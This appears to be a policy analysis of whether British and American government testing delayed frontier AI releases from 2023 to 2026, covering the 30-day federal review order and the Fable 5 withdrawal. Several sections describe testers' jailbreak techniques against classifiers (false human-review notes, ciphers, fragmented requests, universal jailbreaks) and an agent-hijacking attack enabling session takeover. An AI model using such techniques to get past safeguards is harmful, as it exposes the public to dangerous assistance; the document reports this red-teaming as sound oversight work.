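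UK AISI is also trying to run its tests with fewer resources. It hopes to use runs with smaller budgets to predict how a model would perform with a large one. It has also released a tool that it says stops a test once the result is precise enough. These methods could reduce some of the need for longer testing windows, but the institute still plans to use very large budgets for its hardest tasks.

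### Why critics call testing slow and testers feel rushed

The critics and the testers are mostly describing different systems. Castro and others who compared AI testing to drug or aircraft approval worried that the government could make a company wait for years. In the voluntary tests of 2024 and 2025, the developer decided when to give testers the model and when to release it. If a test was running late, the testers had to cut it short unless the developer chose to delay the release.

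Testers have complained for years about how little time they get. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said that testing rigorously on "tight timelines" was a key challenge, especially before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside testers.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 model, also objects that a few days is not enough. Its author would probably have been comfortable with the release after proper testing, but did not think the model had gone through it. The commentary says Anthropic releases a model every month or two. At that pace, a test of 20 business days would take up roughly half to nearly all of the time between releases.

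The short windows are good evidence that long government tests were not slowing releases in late 2025 and early 2026, at least at Anthropic. They do not show what happens when the government can make a company wait, and the 30-day federal review window of 2026 is more than three times as long as any known government window in the table.

Testers can get more time without delaying a launch. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Evaluators already inside could start work weeks before a model is ready. It is not clear that government testers will get the same access.

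More staff could also help. Charnock and colleagues assumed a team of fixed size when they compared short and long testing windows, but a larger team could do more in the same week. UK AISI would find it easier to add staff than CAISI, which has a much smaller budget. But extra staff can't do much to speed up a single long test run, or to help when a model arrives three working days before the deadline and does something nobody had planned to test.

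## Was any release held back between 2023 and spring 2026?

Government testing probably didn't hold back any release for long, if at all. None of the developers' reports, government test results and news stories discussed below mentions a general release that a government test postponed before June 2026. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before British testers had access to it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the British testers could check its repaired safeguards. The closest case to a government hold came in April 2026, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had already decided not to put that model on general release.

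### Britain's first tests

By February 2024, developers were asking Britain to test their models faster. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which relays a Financial Times story, says they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the AI Safety Institute found a fault. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, answered that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice", according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government said that if a fault was found, it would expect developers to "take any relevant action ahead of launching", in a statement quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

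The government expected developers to fix problems before launch, though no law required it. A bad test result could therefore have delayed a developer that complied. The request for a timetable is evidence that companies worried about slow tests, but it doesn't show that a test delayed a launch.

The British institute was also unlikely to demand a postponement, because it depended on the developers' cooperation for access to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that the leading developers had promised "early or priority access", before anyone had settled what this meant. His officials asked for the models' trained parameters, which the companies considered out of the question. The officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could test through a chat interface, and they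 concluded that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME.

The institute also tested few models before launch. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, and TIME names three that it tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. As many as 13 of the 16 may therefore have already been public when tested. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test said it found no significant new risks. That left Google with nothing new to fix, so the test could have delayed the launch only by taking too long.

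Even when testers had early access, it may have been limited. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the first version of that model, quotes Anthropic's statement that UK AISI tested a "near-final model". The post speculates that the testers had only the most basic kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything more.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out on October 22, 2024. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 before it came out on December 5. The table compares each model's scores with the best score among the older models the institutes also ran. The figures come from NIST's account of the Sonnet test and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

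| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, 40 cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI, improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

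On most of the tests, the new models did no better or only slightly better than models already available to the public, and some of the differences may fall within the margin of error. This gave the developers little reason to wait. The main exception with o1 was cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no comparison model had solved. Its low scores elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but they thought a better-tuned version might score higher.

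The worst result concerned Claude's safeguards. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI added some of its own and found that people could "routinely" get past the version of the safeguards it tested. NIST doesn't say what Anthropic changed in response, or whether it changed anything before the release.

Both institutes pointed out that other AI systems had the same weakness. This model's dangerous abilities were also mostly close to those of models already on the market, so holding it back would have done little to protect the public. The case suggests that in 2024 a poor result on safeguards was not enough to stop a launch, though Anthropic may have made some fixes in the days remaining before release.

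The institutes published nothing about o1's safeguards. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the two governments' tests but not the results, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed anything because of them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before its British test

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. In August, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release. The British test can't have delayed the launch.

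Google was also slow to publish its own safety results. The first version of the model card, a document about how developers built and tested a model, appeared 22 days after the release with only a short section on safety. A fuller version followed on April 28 and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In response, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise that Google and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to disclose whether governments took part in their safety tests. Their accusation appeared in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories asked the company to say, for every release, which government agencies had tested the model and exactly when. An answer would have supplied much of the evidence about delay that is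 now missing.

Google DeepMind rejected the accusation, saying that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The statement is consistent with what the company told TIME, because it didn't say that the British check came before the release.

Google opened the model to all its free users within days of the March release, which made the release a general one by any ordinary definition, as the parliamentarians also argued. A Google executive had earlier explained the missing safety report by calling the release "experimental", which would mean that UK AISI could still test the model before the real launch.

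The British government reacted mildly. When asked in July 2025 whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments, the minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories to honour them and that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Google appears to have changed its practice afterwards, since a parliamentary question from January 2026 refers to the company giving UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment.

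If Google's own dates are right, it kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from UK AISI before launch. That conflicts with a later Financial Times description of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, as the first major model that a developer had withheld in this way, according to TNW.

### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

With its 2025 models, Anthropic began to describe what government testers had found and how it responded. Its post of September 12, 2025 covers Constitutional Classifiers, the company's jailbreak defences, which both institutes tested repeatedly.

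The testers found they could get a harmful request past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. They also disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, which led Anthropic to improve its detection. When they broke harmful text into fragments that looked innocent separately, Anthropic adjusted its filters to catch it. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

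The testers built one universal jailbreak that needed more than a patch. It encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic says this led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to stop the whole class of attack.

Work of that kind could plausibly delay a launch, since rebuilding a system usually takes longer than fixing a single vulnerability. Whether it did depends on when the testers found the jailbreak. Anthropic says they found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but it doesn't say when they found this one or how long any repair took. If they found it in an early prototype, Anthropic could have rebuilt the classifiers while other teams finished the model, and a discovery after the release can't have delayed it. Only a discovery shortly before launch would have forced Anthropic to choose between waiting and releasing the model with a known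 vulnerability.

Anthropic does not mention moving a launch date. It says it kept daily contact with the testers during "critical phases", which would have let its engineers start fixing problems without waiting for a final report.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. It includes the only repair time either company gives, which is for ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July 2025 that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf.

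CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team learn how the system worked. The team then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. It first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them, but then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI agent mistakes for its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

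CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem "within one business day". The order of events in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found the flaws after launch, too late to delay the release.

If CAISI had found the same flaws before launch, a repair this quick would have delayed the release by a few days at most. Waiting for CAISI to find them could have delayed it much longer, because CAISI had to work out that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous together. OpenAI does not say how long that took.

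UK AISI's work with OpenAI is more relevant to launch dates because much of it came earlier. The institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

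The institute attacked a prototype in repeated rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it after each one. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to make engineering changes to the products, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the classifiers that look for dangerous content. OpenAI also closed gaps in the products' configuration that could let people get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

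By the end of this period, testers could still develop universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before they finished. According to OpenAI, UK AISI agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix the problems in the British reports. It does say the work wasn't tied to any individual launch, which is a good reason to think that most of it didn't delay a release. The testing began roughly three months before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI had time to fix early findings while it was still preparing the model. A weakness found in the last week could have delayed the release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any were found that late.

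OpenAI and Anthropic both had reasons to speak well of the arrangement. OpenAI says that cooperating with governments helps increase adoption of its products. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also argues for a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads the testing. A story about government testers delaying GPT-5 would not have helped that case. Anthropic used its post to encourage other developers to take part.

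The testers were not independent sources either, because they needed the companies' goodwill. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute said it was pleased with the two posts and referred readers to them for details, and NIST did much the same.

The posts are most believable where they admit something embarrassing, because neither company gained much by disclosing that government staff had repeatedly beaten its safeguards, or that an attacker might have taken over a customer's session. Their omissions are harder to judge. If a test had made a company miss a launch date, the company could have published the same posts without mentioning the delay.

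### GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is the clearest case of a launch going ahead without the testers' approval. CAISI and UK AISI both tested the model before the release. Each received a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer cyber requests.

Their findings were more serious than those of 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the model solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts; the best result any model had achieved was three in ten. UK AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had a way in. But the simulation lacked many of the defences that real networks have, and the model failed a separate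 test on an industrial control system. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

UK AISI's experts also developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times.

UK AISI would normally have attacked the new version to see whether the repairs worked. But the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not check the final safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks verified in its other outside testing campaigns, but those results don't show whether it blocked the one UK AISI had found.

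OpenAI evidently didn't think it had to fix the configuration and wait for a second test, as a company that needed the institute's approval would have done. The repairs may still have taken some time before launch, but OpenAI doesn't say how much. It also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. If the engineers made their changes during that period, the jailbreak may not have delayed the release.

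### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 by its own choice. It gave staff access to an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. It worried that attackers would use these abilities if it released the model to everyone. In early April, it gave about 50 partners access for defensive use.

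In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to the cyber abilities it saw in its own testing. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. Government bodies were among the outside testers, and Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment. Those results may have strengthened its view, but nothing in the card suggests a government asked for the restriction.

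UK AISI, one of the testers, published its evaluation within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. AISI reports that it later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30 that UK AISI had found GPT-5.5's cyber abilities comparable to those of Mythos, yet ordinary customers could already use GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged that its safeguards and its restricted programme for cyber professionals were enough, while Anthropic preferred to limit the whole model to chosen partners. That two models with similar results were released so differently suggests that the government's findings did not decide which models came out.

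The government did step in later that month. Members of the administration told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to an official who asked to remain anonymous in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The expansion would have brought the number of organisations with access to about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

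One reason for the objection was a lack of computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new organisations. The company said the expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The announcement came 34 days after the official spoke to Bloomberg. If Anthropic had been ready to add the 70 organisations at the end of April, some of them may have waited about five weeks because of the White House.

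That would harm those organisations, particularly if they needed the model to find flaws in their own software. But it would not delay general release, because Anthropic was not offering one. The objection came from the White House rather than from CAISI or UK AISI, and press reports attributed it to computing power, not a test result.

### Could a postponement have gone unreported?

Britain's government does not normally disclose enough for outsiders to notice a delayed release. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A year earlier, TIME had found that the institute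 often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them.

However, the White House's objection to the Mythos plan did not stay secret. An official described a private conversation about a limited preview, and several newspapers soon reported it. If the government had held back a popular product for a month, more people would have known, including the customers and business partners expecting the launch, and someone would probably have talked. A three-day delay while engineers repaired a filter would have been much easier to keep quiet, and few reporters would have thought it worth covering.

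Suppose, to use invented numbers, that outsiders would hear about a month-long hold 80% of the time but about a three-day slip only 5% of the time. Hearing nothing about a particular model would then cut the odds of a month-long hold to a fifth of what they were, but would lower the odds of a three-day slip by only 5%.

The published cases may also have gone more smoothly than most. Most of the two institutes' tests don't appear in the accounts above. Developers choose which collaborations to describe, and they have little reason to pick one that went badly.

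The developers' actions after bad test results are stronger evidence than the silence. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two governments had broken through its safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without the second test that would have shown whether its repairs worked. Neither company acted as if it needed permission, so it is unlikely that government testers held back a general release for weeks before June 2026. Repairs may still have delayed a release by a few days, most likely when Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers, if the testers found the problem close to a launch.

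## What does the 30-day federal review window ask of developers?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the US government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. Taking part is voluntary. The review could delay a participating developer's launch by more than a month or not at all, depending mainly on how much other work is left when officials receive the model. The administration finished the detailed rules in August but has not published them. Under those rules, developers would reportedly submit models that are almost ready to launch, which makes a delay more likely.

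### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, had a window of up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. He added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker," according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of the officials and others who spoke anonymously to Nextgov said he called it off because several chief executives couldn't attend.

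Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues reported for Reuters that day that industry advocates feared for profits if the order slowed new models or led companies to change how the models performed. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays a Politico account that the administration was also divided, into three camps. David Sacks favoured innovation over regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look, which is roughly what Trump signed 12 days later.

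The text of the rejected draft made the review voluntary and included the same clause against mandatory licensing as the signed order, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's review as mandatory. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only two notable differences. The signed order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window.

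The shorter window can greatly reduce launch delays. In the earlier invented example, the developer had 25 days of its own work left, and a 30-day test delayed its launch by 8 days. A full 90-day review would delay it by 68 days, and a 14-day review would not delay it.

### What the order says

The third section of the White House order, which covers testing, tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold to be a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see how its model scored.

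The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with biological weapons would fall outside it. The section doesn't mention CAISI, although the centre has done most of the government's earlier testing of unreleased models.

A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer, so a developer that asks late may lose time before the review starts. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Officials could finish in a week, but the order has no rule for what happens if they want more than 30 days or find a serious problem.

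The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for this second stage. If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then get two weeks of early access, ordinary customers get the model at least 44 days after the government does.

The developer and the government choose the partners together. Developers previously chose their own partners, although the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add more for Mythos Preview in April. In July, unnamed sources described a stricter arrangement to CNBC, whose story ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One source said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners. A White House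 official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

These accounts are hard to reconcile, because the choice of partners is part of a release's scope. If the anonymous source is right, a company could pick its launch date and still be unable to release the model first to the customers it wanted.

The section ends with a rule that it cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts what officials can do under that section but not under other powers, such as the export controls that the government used against Anthropic later that month. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

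### What the unpublished rules reportedly add

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. By early July they were discussing benchmarks, timelines and access with the companies, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times. An official later said the framework was final, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports.

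On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with a small group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Companies that the White House didn't invite had to guess what was in the framework, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

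Most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". If they are right, the framework may reach beyond the cyber abilities named in the order. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. The table separates published terms from reported ones.

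| Point | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Text of the order |
| Classified cyber benchmark, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered | Text of the order |
| Joint choice of trusted partners | Text of the order |
| Government approval of the partners | One unnamed source, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* |
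| Models submitted as close to launch as possible | Unnamed sources, in Axios; Nolan also reports it |
| Open-weight models left out | Unnamed sources, in Axios and Nolan |
| Limits on employees' access during the review | Unnamed sources, in Axios; Nolan repeats it |
| Secure storage and detailed access logs | Unnamed sources, in Axios; Nolan repeats it |

Two reports of the same point aren't necessarily two independent confirmations, because the reporters may have spoken to the same people.

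### When would 30 days delay a launch?

The delay formula compares the time the government's part takes with the time the developer still needs for its own work. In the invented cases below, testing starts two days after the developer offers the model, officials use all 30 days, and repairs take one day. The last column adds a 14-day partner preview that the developer would not otherwise have held. It assumes the developer can continue its own work throughout.

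| Developer's own work left | Delay from the review | Delay from the review and preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 40 days | 0 days | 7 days |
| 25 days | 8 days | 22 days |
| 5 days | 28 days | 42 days |

The review adds nothing if the developer has at least 33 days of other work left, or fewer if officials finish early.

Asking for models close to launch pushes developers towards the bottom of the table. The government has a good reason to ask, because results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. But a developer with a nearly finished model has less work to do while it waits. It may still have to prepare servers or sign up customers, which it can do during the review. A company that has already done this work could lose most of a month.

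Outsiders may not notice the time lost to the review if developers plan for it. The law firm Skadden's summary of the order, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

### Why limits on staff could cost more than a late launch

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but didn't say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. It could conceivably mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risks while the government has access. If Nolan's reading is right, the rule could burden developers more than any other part of the framework.

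Losing access to the model during the review could delay the launch. The formula assumes that the developer can work during the review, but safety tests and final tuning need the model. Suppose a developer has 35 days of work left, and a 30-day review starts at once and finds no problems. If staff can use the model throughout, the launch still comes on day 35. If they can't, and 15 days of the work need the model, they can finish only the other 20 days' work during the review. The launch then comes on day 45, ten days late.

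The other disadvantage would be to work on later models, because AI companies use their unreleased models internally, including to build the next ones. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that it already saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and expected this to increase competitive pressure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of AI, argues that they have an incentive to reach artificial general intelligence first while releasing less to the public. For a company with that aim, using its best model internally may be worth more than selling it a few weeks earlier.

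Suppose that staff work 20% faster with a new model than with its predecessor. If they go without it for 30 days, they lose six days' worth of work at the old pace, which takes five days to make up once they have the model back. That is less than most of the launch delays in the table, but the losses add up. A developer that loses five days of research in every review is 50 days behind after ten reviews, while one that launches every model eight days late stays eight days behind. If the new model made staff 50% faster, each review would set research back by ten days.

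These numbers are invented and assume a complete ban, whereas the sources mentioned only limits. Staff could also do much of their work before handing the model over. Some restriction also has a security rationale. Nolan notes that many governance proposals overlook companies' internal use of unreleased models, and that one such model at OpenAI had been involved in a breach of another AI company, Hugging Face.

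### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models appear to avoid the wait. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion comes from the framework. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. It is therefore unclear what officials might ask of an American open-weight developer before release.

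Nolan reports that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. Some people in the industry expect the opposite, because they think customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also don't know whether they could choose to submit a model.

The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would probably have had little influence on those companies anyway. But the gap is strange for a security measure, because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

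### Is the review really voluntary?

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", in a statement quoted by LaCasse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Neither company objected to the 30 days in those statements, but both made them before seeing how the government would use the order.

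OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the day after Trump signed the order. The company proposed that Congress require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the centre had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend fixes but not approve or block a launch. The developer would decide whether to launch, then publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would also set clear thresholds for when an updated model needed another evaluation, so that small changes would not each require one.

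OpenAI's plan includes a legal deadline but doesn't specify a number of days. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. This would firmly limit the testing time in the delay formula, which the June order doesn't do. But a small agency could miss the deadline often, leaving the required test incomplete. The plan tries to avoid this by giving CAISI more money and staff first. In September, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

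Adam Thierer, who had also criticised Biden's order, thought Trump's system might be worse. In comments that Nolan quotes, he called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. The Center for American Progress, which is well to Thierer's left, also calls it de facto licensing and says it is "voluntary" in name only. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, said more mildly that the old fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

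The text of the order does not support the charge of licensing, because it gives nobody the power to refuse permission. Forlini asks how the administration could enforce a voluntary process. Whether the charge holds depends on what officials do outside the text and whether developers think they can safely refuse. Three weeks after the signing, with the framework still unfinished, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A company that saw this might reasonably think it has to comply with the next request.

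### Demands to publish the rules

The secrecy has brought together groups that disagree about regulation. Twenty-eight of them sent Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wants stronger federal rules, signed alongside Thierer's R Street Institute, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asked it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

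Others made similar complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in a post Forlini quotes. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria or the reasons for the outcomes. Five Democratic senators criticised the government's oversight as unpredictable in a letter announced on August 4 by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). In the text published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), they ask for a public framework set in law, so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road".

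Secrecy can cause delay if developers leave extra time in their schedules because they don't know the standard. The companies at the August meeting know more than their competitors, but even they reportedly received no clear definition of which models are covered. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules on staff access, and the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking.

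The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The rules were still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether they prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, UK AISI could lose pre-release access to American models, even when a developer wants it to test them.

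## Why was Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn after release?

The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Export controls are a separate power from pre-deployment testing. American and British government testers had examined the safeguards before launch, and the model was released on the planned date. The US testers had more influence on when the model came back, which was on July 1.

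### Tests before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, for defensive cyber work, and built Fable 5 for general release with stronger safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of the model's hacking abilities, but thought the new safeguards were strong enough for a general release.

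In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company doesn't say how many of those hours came from the governments. It says nobody found a universal jailbreak, but it reported in its launch post that UK AISI "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

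CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Fable 5's system card, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". As with GPT-5.5 in April, a weakness that British testers had found did not stop the launch.

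Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the June 9 date several times and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said it had explicit approval, though the article doesn't name any official who gave it. Administration officials replied that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 order on voluntary review.

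It is unclear what Anthropic would have had to do to follow the order. It released Fable 5 seven days after Trump signed the order, before the agencies had written the rules for the review. The order also divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies, as the Center for AI Safety points out, so Anthropic may have satisfied the testers it usually worked with but not the officials who later objected. A 30-day review starting on the day of the order could have lasted until July 2, a day after Fable 5 became available again following its shutdown.

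### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the bypass, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled on another subject. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

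In Fortune's account, the shutdown began with a remark on an unrelated call. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different account from Politico, whose unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If the source is right, officials were already using a private company to check Fable 5 after its release.

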